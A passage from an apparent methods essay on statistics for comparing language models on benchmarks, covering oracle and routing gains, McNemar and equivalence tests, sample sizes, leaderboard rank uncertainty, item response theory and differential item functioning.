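On the puzzles, nine models together have an oracle score of 91.2%, while GPT-6.1 alone scores 76.7%. Judging by the reruns, a second run of GPT-6.1 would raise its oracle score to about 82%, nearly the same as adding Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 18 puzzles that GPT-6.1 failed, noticeably more than expected from a rerun. But Opus 4.8 ran in different software and with no limit on its reasoning, which may explain part of the gain.

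The same comparison weakens Maloo's case for sending different tasks to different models. The top eight models together passed 113 tasks, or 51%, compared with 28% for Opus 4.6 alone. Under the Beta assumption, Opus 4.6 would pass 56% of the tasks at least once in eight runs. It may be more consistent than the assumption implies, but without results from repeated runs, we can't attribute the increase to using different models.

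In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) gave three models 615 questions from business school cases. Another model graded the responses, with partial credit, against checklists based on the instructors' solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4%, GPT-5.4 87.2% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview 81.6%. Taking the best of the three scores on each question gives an oracle score of 92.8%, about 4.5 points more than the best single model.

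Chance alone could produce a gain of that size, even if the models had the same strengths. Suppose three equally good models had scores that varied randomly on each question, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Taking the best of the three scores on each question would give an average about 4.2 points higher than any one model's, ignoring the ceiling at 100%. Checklists have about 14 criteria on average, so gaining or losing a single criterion moves the score by about 7 points. The oracle uses only one score per model and question, so we can't separate this luck from lasting differences.

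Grading could also contribute. Patel and colleagues had three judges grade the same responses. The judges ranked the models in the same order overall but agreed only moderately on individual questions, with an average correlation of about 0.61.

The three models score lowest in largely the same disciplines. Their rankings of the disciplines by score have an agreement of 0.79, where 0 means unrelated rankings and 1 means identical ones. This is little help in predicting results on individual questions, because discipline explains only 3.6% of the variation in question scores. The benchmark probably falls between the nested and crossing cases, but its published overlap data are too coarse to place it more exactly.

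### How much could choosing among models gain?

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, avoid part of this problem by running every model ten times. They tested 21 models, mostly from 2025, on 16 benchmarks and report that choosing among models reduces errors by 54%, or by 82% with repeated runs. Most of them work at Martian, which sells software that picks a model for each request (model routing) and so has an interest in large gains.

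The 54% comes from a stricter oracle, which picks the model with the highest chance of success on each item and counts that chance rather than the result of a particular run. Combining two identical models this way would produce no gain, so the gain reflects differences between the models that persist across runs.

Ten runs are too few to know each model's chance of solving an item exactly, so picking the model with the best record favours lucky models and inflates the oracle score. If all 21 models had a 50% chance on an item, the best record among them would average about 79%, although no choice of model could do better than 50%. To remove this bias, Fowler and colleagues measured how the oracle score falls as the number of runs grows and extrapolated to an unlimited number. The correction lowered the average score only from 89.4% to 88.8%, but it was 4.5 points on BigCodeBench, a programming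 benchmark.

The 82% figure measures a different case, in which all 21 models try each item ten times and a judge picks a right answer if any of the 210 attempts contains one. Fowler and colleagues state that they assume the judge costs nothing and never makes a mistake, but the paper's title says that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance.

The table gives their average scores, along with the reduction in errors calculated from those averages:

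| What the oracle picks | Average accuracy | Published error reduction | Reduction in the average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the best single model on each benchmark | 82.4% | – | – |
| The model with the best chance on each item | 88.8% | 54% | 36% |
| A right answer from any model, one run each | 91.7% | 66% | 53% |
| A right answer from any model, ten runs each | 95.2% | 82% | 73% |

The published reductions are larger because Fowler and colleagues average the percentage reductions in error from each benchmark. A rise from 97.4% to 99.5% on one set of Python tasks counts as an 80% reduction. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models in a command line, a rise from 40.8% to 49.0% counts as only 14%, though the gain is 8.2 percentage points rather than 2.1. Both ways of averaging are legitimate, but the reduction in the average error is closer to what someone with an equal number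 of tasks from each benchmark would notice.

The last two rows can mean very little for multiple-choice questions. The oracle reaches 100% on GPQA Diamond with one run per model, but each question has four options, so if 21 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 99.8% of the time.

The stricter oracle is less vulnerable to guessing, but not immune. A model that always chooses option C when it doesn't know the answer will always be right on such questions when the key is C, and the oracle would count this as a lasting strength. More importantly, a real router would gain less than the 54% ceiling, because it would have to predict from the question alone which model is most likely to be right. Fowler and colleagues didn't test such a router.

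### Why some results are nested and others cross

The number of runs can't explain the contrast between the proofs and the programming tasks. Noise makes results look less nested, so the benchmark with one run per task should show more crossing than the one with five, but it showed less. Noise can explain part of the crossing on the puzzles and perhaps much of it on KWBench.

A large difference in ability makes nesting more likely, and Astra's lead of 70 tasks clearly contributes on AutoformBench. But Sol leads Gemini by only 6.5 percentage points there and still solved 97% of the tasks Gemini solved. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 17.2 points, yet Fable scored higher on 28 of the 100 tasks. Because the benchmark gives partial credit, some of those 28 margins could be tiny, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it makes it unlikely that the gap in ability is the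 whole explanation.

We can check whether partial credit creates the crossing by counting only tasks on which a model earned full credit in all five runs. Astra did so on 15 tasks and Opus 5.5 on 9, with 4 in common. The results still cross under this strict pass mark, since 11 tasks were passed by Astra alone and 5 by Opus alone. Unreliable grading is also unlikely to be the cause, because automatic checks decide more than 99% of the total credit on ExpertCrowd-SWE.

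The choice of tasks matters more. Vrdoljak and colleagues selected their final 100 tasks to be difficult for current models, which removes tasks that every model would solve. AutoformBench includes 129 tasks that all nine models solved and 59 that none did. If we leave those out, 153 tasks remain:

| Tasks counted | Both solved | Only Sol | Only Gemini | Neither solved | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
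| All 341 | 173 | 28 | 6 | 134 | 0.80 |
| The 153 on which some models differ | 44 | 28 | 6 | 75 | 0.55 |

The two models' answers haven't changed, but their error consistency falls by almost a third. A benchmark built from tasks that separate models will therefore make them look less alike. This test is harsher than the selection for ExpertCrowd-SWE, which kept tasks that are hard for everyone. Of the 50 remaining tasks that Gemini solves, Sol still solves 44, compared with about 24 if their errors were independent. Selection can explain some of the lower consistency on the programming tasks, but it doesn't turn results where one model solves nearly everything the other does into results where each solves a similar number of tasks that the other misses.

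Some differences between Opus 5.5 and Astra on ExpertCrowd-SWE may also come from their tools, since each model used the ones its developer designed for it. Arnal and colleagues measured such an effect by running Opus 5 both in their own software and in Anthropic's Claude Code. Opus 5 solved 198 tasks in both, another 20 only in Claude Code, and another 13 only in the other software. The two runs therefore differed on 33 tasks, almost exactly as many as Sol and Gemini did.

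In 18 of the 20 cases that only Claude Code solved, the other version followed the same mathematical approach but stopped too early. Even so, the error consistency between the two versions was 0.79. If tools had a similar effect on programming, they couldn't alone lower the correlation to 0.42. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to run all models with the same tools, which would test this directly.

The kind of task remains a plausible explanation. In Lean, a model can check whether its proof works before submitting it, and keep going if it doesn't. Without either tool for checking proofs, Sol solved only 4 of the 72 repeated tasks and Gemini only 1. Difficulty also seems to depend mostly on how much mathematics a model has to build. The longer Astra's proof of a theorem was, the fewer other models had solved it (rank correlation −0.84). Arnal and colleagues found little sign that models specialised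 in particular fields.

On the programming tasks, by contrast, the checks that decide the score are hidden. A model may submit work that appears to meet the request but lacks something the project's maintainers would insist on, and different models could easily miss different requirements. On one task about cancelling jobs in a queue, Opus 5.5 scored zero in all five runs, while the much weaker DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%.

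None of the published results can isolate the effect of hidden checks. The proof-checking experiment comes closest, but one and four solved tasks are too few to compare the overlap. A better test would give the same models the same programming tasks twice, once with the checks hidden and once with permission to run them. If hidden checks cause models to solve tasks that others miss, then letting the models run the checks and see what they missed should bring the set of tasks a weaker model solves closer to being a subset of those a stronger model solves.

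## When a place in a ranking can be trusted

A model ranks above another because it got more items right. Whether it would stay ahead on other items of the same kind depends on the size of its lead and on the discordance, which is how often one model is right and the other is wrong. A lead of 20 items in 1,000 is convincing if the discordance is low, but it could easily be luck if the discordance is high.

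### Testing a gap in accuracy

The standard test for this dates from 1947 and bears the name of the statistician Quinn McNemar. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, apply it to language models. It is a paired comparison, because it uses the difference between the two models on each item, and it works in three steps:

1. Count the items that only A got right and the items that only B got right. The other items don't affect the gap, so the test ignores them.
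2. Assume that the two models are equally accurate on items of this kind. Each of the counted items is then as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a coin.
3. Calculate how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the real one. This is the p-value, and by convention a result below 5% is significant.

With more than a few dozen such items, there is a shortcut:

test statistic = ("only A" − "only B")² / ("only A" + "only B")

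A value above 3.84 is significant at 5%. Here are five invented pairs of models on 1,000 items:

| Only A | Only B | Gap | Discordance | Test statistic | p-value (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 95 | 2 points | 21% | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 10 | 2 points | 4% | 10 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 0 | 2 points | 2% | 20 | 0.000002 |
| 105 | 105 | 0 | 21% | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2% | 0 | 1 |

The first three pairs of models could all have the same two scores, 71% and 69%. In the first pair, 210 questions were answered correctly by only one of the models, and they split 115 to 95. Tossing a coin 210 times would give a split at least that uneven about one time in five. In the third pair, the higher-scoring model got every question right that the other did, plus some more, so luck is practically ruled out as an explanation for the gap.

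On a small benchmark, some leads can't be significant, however the models' disagreements are split. If two models disagree on only five items and all five favour the same model, the p-value is 6%. With six items it is 3%, so a lead must be at least six items to be significant at the 5% level, which is three points on GPQA Diamond. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores 94.3% and GPT-5.4 scores 92.8%, a gap of about three questions, so one run of each model can't show that Gemini's lead is real.

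### What "no significant difference" leaves open

McNemar's test checks whether the gap in accuracy between two models is larger than chance would explain. If their scores are equal, it finds no difference in accuracy, no matter how many items one model gets right and the other gets wrong, as the last two rows of the table show.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports that a compressed model and its original had the same score on 198 items from one MMLU subject, although compression had turned 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right. The p-value was 1, even though about a third of the marks had changed. This was the most extreme of 145 comparisons in which the two scores were equal. In 128 of them, the two models got different items right.

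A non-significant difference in accuracy is no evidence that two models are interchangeable. It isn't good evidence that they are equally accurate either, because the benchmark may have been too small to detect a gap. Singh recommends an equivalence test instead. The tester chooses a margin, which is the largest gap that wouldn't matter, such as 2 points, and then checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between -2 and 2 points. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none came with a stated margin.

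If the models really are equally accurate, an equivalence test with an 80% chance of success needs

items needed = 8.56 × discordance / margin²

An equivalence test with a margin of 2 points needs about 4,500 items if the discordance is 21%, meaning that exactly one of the two models is right on 21% of the items. Singh's tables use a constant of 6.18, which gives only a 60% chance of success. An equivalence test also compares only accuracy, so two models can pass it even with a discordance of 21%.

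Evidence that models are interchangeable has to put an upper limit on the discordance itself. If the discordance in a sample of n items is d, we can be 95% confident that the true figure is below roughly

d + 1.645 × √(d(1 − d) / n)

The approximation fails when d is zero, and the limit is then about 3/n. Two models with identical marks on all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond could still get different marks on up to 1.5% of similar questions. Someone who uses the answers themselves, not just the marks, needs the same kind of limit on how often the answers differ.

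For models that answer with some randomness, this standard may be too strict, since even two runs of one model could fail it. A better target is then the lasting part of the discordance, which is the discordance minus the models' average self-disagreement. With at least two runs of each model, a tester can resample the benchmark's items a thousand times, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the lasting part each time. The 95th percentile of the results is an approximate upper limit. If that limit is 2%, the two models' chances of solving an item differ by at most about 14 percentage points (root mean square).

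Dutta and colleagues proposed judging compressed models by their flips, the answers whose marks change between right and wrong. Kübler and colleagues object that flips happen even without compression, since rerunning Llama 3.1 8B changed 1.3% of the marks. They also compared two compressed versions of that model on 25,282 items. One changed 9.0% of the marks and lost 0.79 points of accuracy, a loss that would occur by chance about twice in 100,000 cases. The other changed 8.7% of the marks and lost no accuracy. They are right that flips are a poor guide to whether a model has become worse, but counting flips is a good way to tell whether it has become different, with the rerun as the baseline.

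### How many items a comparison needs

The number of items needed to detect a gap is

items needed = 7.85 × (discordance − gap²) / gap²

with the gap and the discordance written as shares, so that one point is 0.01. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it detects a real gap of this size four times out of five.

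By Wang's rule of thumb, two models near 70% accuracy have a discordance of about 21%. Detecting a one-point gap between them requires about 16,500 items (7.85 × 0.21 / 0.0001), more than MMLU-Pro contains. Detecting a half-point gap requires four times as many.

We can also turn the formula round to find the smallest gap that a given benchmark can detect. For small gaps, this is about 2.8 × √(discordance / items):

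| Benchmark | Items | Accuracy of both models | Typical discordance | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 70% | 21% | 1.2 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 92% | 7.4% | 0.7 points |
| GPQA | 448 | 70% | 21% | 6.1 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 94% | 5.6% | 4.7 points |

The discordances in the table come from the same rule of thumb, and measuring the discordance between the two models is always better. The test can still detect a gap below the limit, but it will miss such a gap more than one time in five.

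*PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, includes this calculation for its own leaderboard. It has 322 test items, and the top five systems differ on 3.6% of them on average. At a stricter significance level of 1%, the smallest detectable gap is 3.6 points, while the largest gap among the five is 2.8. It doesn't rank the systems within a single language, which has about 26 items.

A smaller gain can be better evidence of improvement than a larger one if it comes with less discordance. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares techniques for answering questions about long videos with models. A gain of 3.0 points from one technique was better evidence than a gain of 3.5 points from another on the same number of questions, because the first technique changed the marks on far fewer questions.

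Testers lose much of this information if they compare two scores as if they came from different sets of items. They would then need about 33,000 items to detect a one-point gap between two models near 70%, twice as many as in a paired comparison. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks are saturated, meaning that the top models are too close to tell apart. But they used this unpaired method and also replaced each benchmark's size with its square root, to keep the largest benchmarks from dominating. Even a large benchmark like MMLU-Pro counts as only 110 items in their calculation, so a paired test might well separate some of the models they treat as tied.

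Repeated runs reduce the number of items further. If a tester runs each model several times and averages the marks, the discordance in the formula becomes

lasting part + average self-disagreement / number of runs

Suppose that 4 of the 21 percentage points persist across runs, about the most that Wang's results for MATH500 suggest. Averaging five runs of each model then lowers the figure from 21% to 7.4%, and detecting a one-point gap takes about 5,800 items instead of 16,500. But each model has to produce 29,000 answers instead of 16,500, so repeated runs make sense when good items are scarcer than computing time. On the 164 programming tasks of HumanEval, Wang estimates that two typical models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for significance in an unpaired comparison, 8 points in a paired one, and 2 to 4 points in a paired one with averaged runs.

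### Neighbouring ranks on a leaderboard

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applies the formula to item-level results from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The paper calls a pair of models unresolved if the benchmark has too few items to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power at 5% significance.

The first set of results compares five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in pairs on four benchmarks, giving 40 comparisons. Eleven were unresolved, including all seven with a gap of 2 points or less. Every comparison with a gap above 5 points was resolved.

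The second set covers the top ten models on MMLU-Pro in a later version of the leaderboard. Four of the nine pairs of neighbours were unresolved. The table gives Kotawala's counts, with the discordance calculated from them:

| Ranks | Gap (points) | Only the higher-ranked model right | Only the lower-ranked model right | Discordance | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.18 | 253 | 111 | 3.0% | 1,697 |
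| 2 and 3 | 1.73 | 284 | 76 | 3.0% | 778 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.10 | 32 | 20 | 0.4% | **34,092** |
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 1,871 | 1,076 | 24.5% | 433 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 1,680 | 1,454 | 26.0% | 5,787 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.08 | 1,449 | 1,439 | 24.0% | **2.7 million** |
| 7 and 8 | 0.91 | 352 | 242 | 4.9% | 4,628 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 787 | 684 | 12.2% | **13,086** |
| 9 and 10 | 0.22 | 1,227 | 1,200 | 20.2% | **314,370** |

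Figures in bold exceed the benchmark's 12,032 items. The gap between ranks 5 and 6 is slightly larger than the gap between ranks 2 and 3, but confirming it takes seven times as many items.

Kotawala counts a pair of models as resolved only if the gap between them is at least 2.8 standard errors, a stricter standard than the 1.96 required by the usual significance test. The models at ranks 8 and 9 are unresolved by this standard, even though their gap has a p-value below 1%.

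Two of the near-ties look the same on the leaderboard. The models at ranks 3 and 4 scored 70.12% and 70.02%, and those at ranks 6 and 7 scored 61.53% and 61.45%. But the item-by-item correlation between the two models' marks is 0.99 for the first pair and 0.49 for the second. At such similar accuracies, the correlation is close to the error consistency, which implies a discordance of 0.42% for the first pair and 24.2% for the second. Counting the items on which the two models' marks differ gives 0.43% (52 items) and 24.0% (2,888 items).

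Neither pair differs significantly in accuracy by McNemar's test. The first two models, CalmeRys-78B-Orpo and calme-2.4-rys-78b, are practically interchangeable on this benchmark, since one is right and the other wrong on at most about 0.5% of the questions. Their names suggest that they are closely related. But replacing Arcee-Blitz, at rank 6, with Homer-Qwen2.5-72B, at rank 7, loses 1,449 right answers and gains 1,439 others.

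These models are now old. As an illustration, Kotawala also tested four newer ones on 1,350 MMLU-Pro items and again could not resolve a gap, here one of 2.8 points between Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.2.

Anyone repeating such calculations should check how their software counts items. For two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, the correct number is 1,028 items. Three of the five formulas and programs that Kotawala tried are built for unpaired comparisons, and these give 515 if the user adjusts for pairing in the obvious way, by multiplying the result by one minus the correlation.

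### How the mix of items decides the order

So far every item has counted equally. Suppose we give the items different weights, because some kinds of question matter more to us. The items that both models get right or both get wrong still cancel out, which leaves

weighted gap = total weight of "only A" − total weight of "only B"

If A is the stronger model and the results are nested, there are no "only B" items, so no choice of weights puts B ahead. If the results cross, we can always put B ahead by giving the "only B" items enough extra weight. Each must count more than r times as much as an "only A" item, where r is the number of "only A" items divided by the number of "only B" items. For the models at ranks 4 and 5, r is only 1.74, even though they are 6.6 points apart. For those at ranks 6 and 7, it is 1.007. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash on the Lean proofs, where the results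 were almost nested, it is 4.7.

Nobody chooses weights by looking up which model got each item right. If B solved some items by luck, a lead built on them would also shrink in the next run. Realistic choices concern kinds of item, such as how much of a benchmark should be maths. Take two invented models on a benchmark with two subjects:

| | Maths | Law | Half maths, half law | 40% maths, 60% law |
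|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 60% | 70% | 68% |
| Model B | 66% | 72% | 69% | 69.6% |

A leads by 14 points in maths and B by 12 in law, so B moves ahead once maths makes up less than 46% of the items. Each order is correct for its own mix of subjects. If A led in both subjects, no mix of the two could put B ahead, even if B solved many individual items that A failed.

Leaderboards often weight subjects differently. Vals AI gives all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects equal weight, so two models with different strengths could swap places between its ranking and the one published by MMLU-Pro's makers.

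More maths and law questions would measure the leads of 14 and 12 points more precisely. They wouldn't tell us which model is better at history. If we regard the subjects in a benchmark as examples of the many subjects we care about, the number of subjects limits what we can learn, however many items each one has. Kotawala allows for this by multiplying the number of items needed by

1 + (average items per subject − 1) × ICC

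The ICC (intraclass correlation) is the share of the variation in the item-by-item difference between two models that lies between subjects. It is zero if one model's lead is the same in every subject. With this correction, the number of unresolved neighbouring pairs on MMLU-Pro rises from four of nine to six of nine. The two added pairs are ranks 4 and 5, which need 13,621 items instead of 433, and ranks 5 and 6, which need 39,009 instead of 5,787. The extra items would have to come from new subjects. MMLU-Pro has 14 subjects, but at 859 items per subject, the first pair would need about 16 and the second about 45.

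For ranks 4 and 5, the lead varies a lot between subjects even though the ICC is only 0.036. The total variance of the difference is about 0.24, so the between-subject variance is 0.036 × 0.24, or about 0.0087. Its square root is about 9 percentage points, which is how much the lead typically varies around its average of 6.6. If the leads follow a bell curve, the lower-ranked model is ahead in about a quarter of subjects, just as model B is ahead in law.

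For the models ranked 6 and 7, the same calculation gives a lead that varies by about 5 points around an average of almost zero. Random differences between runs wouldn't favour one model throughout a subject, so some of the discordance must be lasting. The lasting part may be small, because differences between subjects account for just 0.3 of the 24 percentage points of discordance.

Someone interested only in these 14 subjects in these proportions can skip the correction. Even with the correction, rank 4's lead over rank 5 is 2.6 standard errors from zero, which meets the usual standard but not Kotawala's. The count of six unresolved pairs also depends on how we group the items. Other sensible groupings left between five and nine pairs unresolved, while random groups left four, the same as no grouping.

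Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, found the same effect on the older MMLU. They had results for 15 models on 100 questions from each of 57 subjects, with every question in 100 different wordings. The wording mattered much less than the subject. The models were clearly distinguishable when they treated all 570,000 marks per model as separate observations, but when they treated the 57 subjects as the observations, the possible ranks overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth.

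Models with nearly equal scores can change order even when a benchmark's mix of subjects stays fixed. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for items on which one model family, such as Qwen or Llama, does better than its general ability would predict. They kept the half of each benchmark where this effect was weakest, while preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty, and rescored models whose results hadn't been used to choose the items. On MMLU-Pro, 47% of the pairs from different families that had been within one point of each other changed order, compared with 18.5% when the half was chosen at random. On three of the other four benchmarks, 31% to 42% of such pairs changed order, again more than with a random half. Only WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, showed no extra reversals.

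For near-ties on MMLU-Pro, the published order thus predicted the order on the more neutral items hardly better than chance. It was much more reliable when the gap was larger. Among all pairs from different families, including near-ties, only 2.5% to 4.2% changed order. No family gained on every benchmark, so Zheng and Yang found no general bias towards one developer's models.

When a leaderboard averages several benchmarks, a model's place can also depend on how they are weighted. *BenchScope* (2026) randomly reweighted the six benchmarks in a ranking of 4,576 models, and even moderate changes in the weights changed the model in first place 19% of the time. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st on the maths benchmark.

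### From pairs of models to places in a ranking

A model's place depends on its comparisons with all the other models. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore give each model a range of ranks. The best rank it could have is one plus the number of models that are significantly better, and the worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. If tests on ten models show that two are significantly better than model A and five are significantly worse, A's place is somewhere from third to fifth.

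Ten models make 45 pairs, so testing each pair at 5% significance is likely to find a few false differences if many of the models are really equal. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For Kotawala's 40 comparisons, this roughly doubles the number of items needed and raises the number of unresolved pairs from 11 to 14.

With very many items, a statistical test can confirm a lead too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest testing whether the lead exceeds a margin chosen in advance, such as 2 points, rather than zero.

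Checking the results while an evaluation is still running also causes false alarms. People tend to stop when the ranking looks clear, which is when a lucky streak is most likely to mislead them. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked the standings 200 times as results came in. Standard rank ranges with a nominal error rate of 5% were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of the simulations.

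Khosravi and Huo's alternative stays valid however often someone checks the results. Comparing two models, A and B, works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets part of the money on each new item that A will outscore B. If A isn't better, the bets are fair at best, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. Reaching 20 dollars is therefore evidence that A is better, whenever it happens. For whole rankings, they combine the winnings from many such bets. The evaluator has to fix the list of models in advance and present the items in random order.

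This protection also requires more items. A similar method that Kotawala used on the MMLU-Pro neighbours needed about 2.15 times as many. It no longer resolved the lead of rank 5 over rank 6, which has a p-value of 0.00006 in a single planned test.

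## Finding the kinds of question on which models differ

The simplest way to find where two models differ is to compare their accuracy task by task. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed 1,348 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, which cover 24 tasks. Two of the models, a version of Phi-3 Mini and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, differ by only 14 right answers in total. But exactly one of them is right on 2,158 items, or 37.5% of the benchmark, and on some tasks they are far apart:

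| Task | Phi | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 tasks | 56.5% | 56.2% |
| Adjective order | 92.0% | 56.0% |
| Geometric shapes | 21.6% | 55.6% |
| Counting objects | 39.2% | 61.2% |

### Patterns that arise by chance

Luo and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration from the 907,878 pairs that the 1,348 models form. Across 24 tasks, those pairs give almost 22 million gaps, some of which would be large by chance alone. The 36-point gap on adjective order is about ten standard errors from zero, which is too large to be due to chance even among 22 million gaps.

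Most gaps are less clear-cut. If we test two equally good models on 24 tasks at 5% significance, there is a 71% chance of finding at least one false difference. The Bonferroni correction deals with this, but only if we count every grouping we tried, and people who explore data rarely keep count. It is safer to choose the groups on one half of the items and check them on the other:

1. Before looking at any results, divide the items at random into two halves.
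2. Search the first half freely, by subject, skill, length or anything else.
3. Write down the few groups on which the models seem to differ, and test only those on the second half.

Suppose two models are equally good at each of 24 tasks and have a discordance of 21%. On half of a 250-item task (125 items), the gap between them has a standard error of about 4 points, and the largest of the 24 gaps would typically be about 9 points. On the other half of that task's items, the gap would average zero. A real gap would appear again, though usually a bit smaller, because picking the largest gap favours tasks where chance exaggerated the difference.

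Near-duplicate questions should go into the same half, because otherwise a lucky answer in one half will probably recur in the other. The medical benchmark MedBullets, for example, contains ten pairs of questions with identical wording, according to *From Small to Large* (2026).

### Differences that follow the answer key

A pattern that passes this check is real, but it may have nothing to do with skill. Web of Lies, a BIG-Bench Hard task, has 250 yes-or-no questions. In Luo and colleagues' data, BgGPT got all 122 questions with the answer "yes" right and all 128 with the answer "no" wrong. Another model, Hebrew-Gemma, had the opposite result on every question. Their scores are 48.8% and 51.2%, and their discordance is 100%. BgGPT probably always answered "yes" and Hebrew-Gemma always "no", but we can't check because the data record only whether each answer was right.

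*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* describes a similar case in the bAbI benchmark, which includes deduction questions about which animal another animal fears. When the researchers grouped the questions by which models tended to get them right, the groups largely matched the animal in the answer. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" were in the same group. Some models seem to have favoured certain animals, whatever the question.

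The scoring method can strengthen such patterns. Luo and colleagues gave 18 models the same multiple-choice prompts and scored them first by the probability of the option's letter, then by the probability of its full text. Questions with the same correct option behaved more alike when scored by letter. Some of the apparent difference between models therefore comes from the scoring method.

Subtracting the effect and ranking the models again doesn't clearly give a better measure of ability. In the main dataset, this moves Phi from 396th place to 814th and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th. When Luo and colleagues tried a similar adjustment on 17 of the 18 models, the correlation between the letter-based and text-based rankings fell from 0.98 to 0.88.

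### What one ability would predict

Item response theory (IRT) tells us what the results should look like if a single ability governed success. In its two-parameter form,

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

This is the formula Jo and colleagues used, rewritten so that the item's difficulty b is on the same scale as the model's ability θ. The factor a is the item's discrimination. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 73% when a is 1 and 88% when a is 2.

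If models differ only in a single ability, two models with the same ability have the same chance of success on every item, and a stronger model has a better chance than a weaker one on every item. A weaker model can still get an item right that a stronger one gets wrong, but only by luck, and equally able models have no lasting differences in which items they get right. If one model keeps beating this prediction on coding and another does so on law, a single ability isn't enough to explain their results.

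In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied a similar formula to whole benchmarks instead of individual items. Their method, which underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, predicted most scores fairly well using one number for each of 179 models. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several Claude models did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different skills.

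### Models with several abilities

The formula extends to several abilities by adding a term for each. With two, it becomes

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = a₁(θ₁ − b₁) + a₂(θ₂ − b₂)

Suppose model A has a reasoning ability of 1 and a knowledge ability of −1, and model B has the reverse. On items with a difficulty of zero and discriminations of 0 or 1, their chances are:

| The item requires | Model A | Model B |
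|---|---|---|
| Only reasoning | 73% | 27% |
| Only knowledge | 27% | 73% |
| Both equally | 50% | 50% |

On a benchmark with equal numbers of each kind, both models would score 50%.

The software estimates the abilities and discriminations from the pattern of marks, without needing information about what each item tests. Researchers then read the items to work out what each ability might be. Adding abilities never worsens the fit to the existing marks, so the fair test is whether they also predict marks that the researchers withheld.

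The resulting groups may not match the benchmark's subjects. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* applied a related method to 72 models' results on 1,000 MMLU-Pro items. The four main dimensions seemed to reflect kinds of thinking, such as multi-step calculation or recall, and questions within physics or psychology varied widely along these dimensions. The labels are tentative, since GPT-5 suggested them and the researchers revised them. But if they are roughly right, comparing models by subject could miss much of the difference between the models.

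### Comparing groups of models of equal ability

Differential item functioning (DIF) is a method from educational testing. It asks whether an item favours one group after we match the groups on overall ability. In this invented example, companies X and Y each have 20 models, and most of X's are strong while most of Y's are weak:

| Item | Models compared | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|---|
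| 1 | Low ability | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| 1 | High ability | 12 of 15 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| 1 | All | 13 of 20 (65%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| 2 | Low ability | 1 of 5 (20%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| 2 | High ability | 9 of 15 (60%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| 2 | All | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

Models of equal ability do equally well on item 1, even though it looks biased towards company X. On item 2, which looks neutral, company Y's models score 20 points higher than other models at each level of ability.

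The standard test, called the Mantel-Haenszel test, compares odds (successes divided by failures). For item 2, company Y's odds are 6/9 in the low group and 4/1 in the high group, while X's are 1/4 and 9/6, so the ratio of Y's odds to X's is 2.67 in both groups. For item 1 the ratio is 1 in both groups. When the groups give different ratios, the test takes a weighted average. With only 40 models, chance would produce a difference at least as large as that on item 2 nearly half the time. DIF therefore needs many models, and few companies have released that many.

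Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tried the method on HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic, matched in three bands of ability. To allow for testing 398 items at once, they simulated 5,000 datasets with no difference between the companies and recorded the largest test statistic in each. They flagged the 13 items whose statistics were higher than 95% of those maximums.

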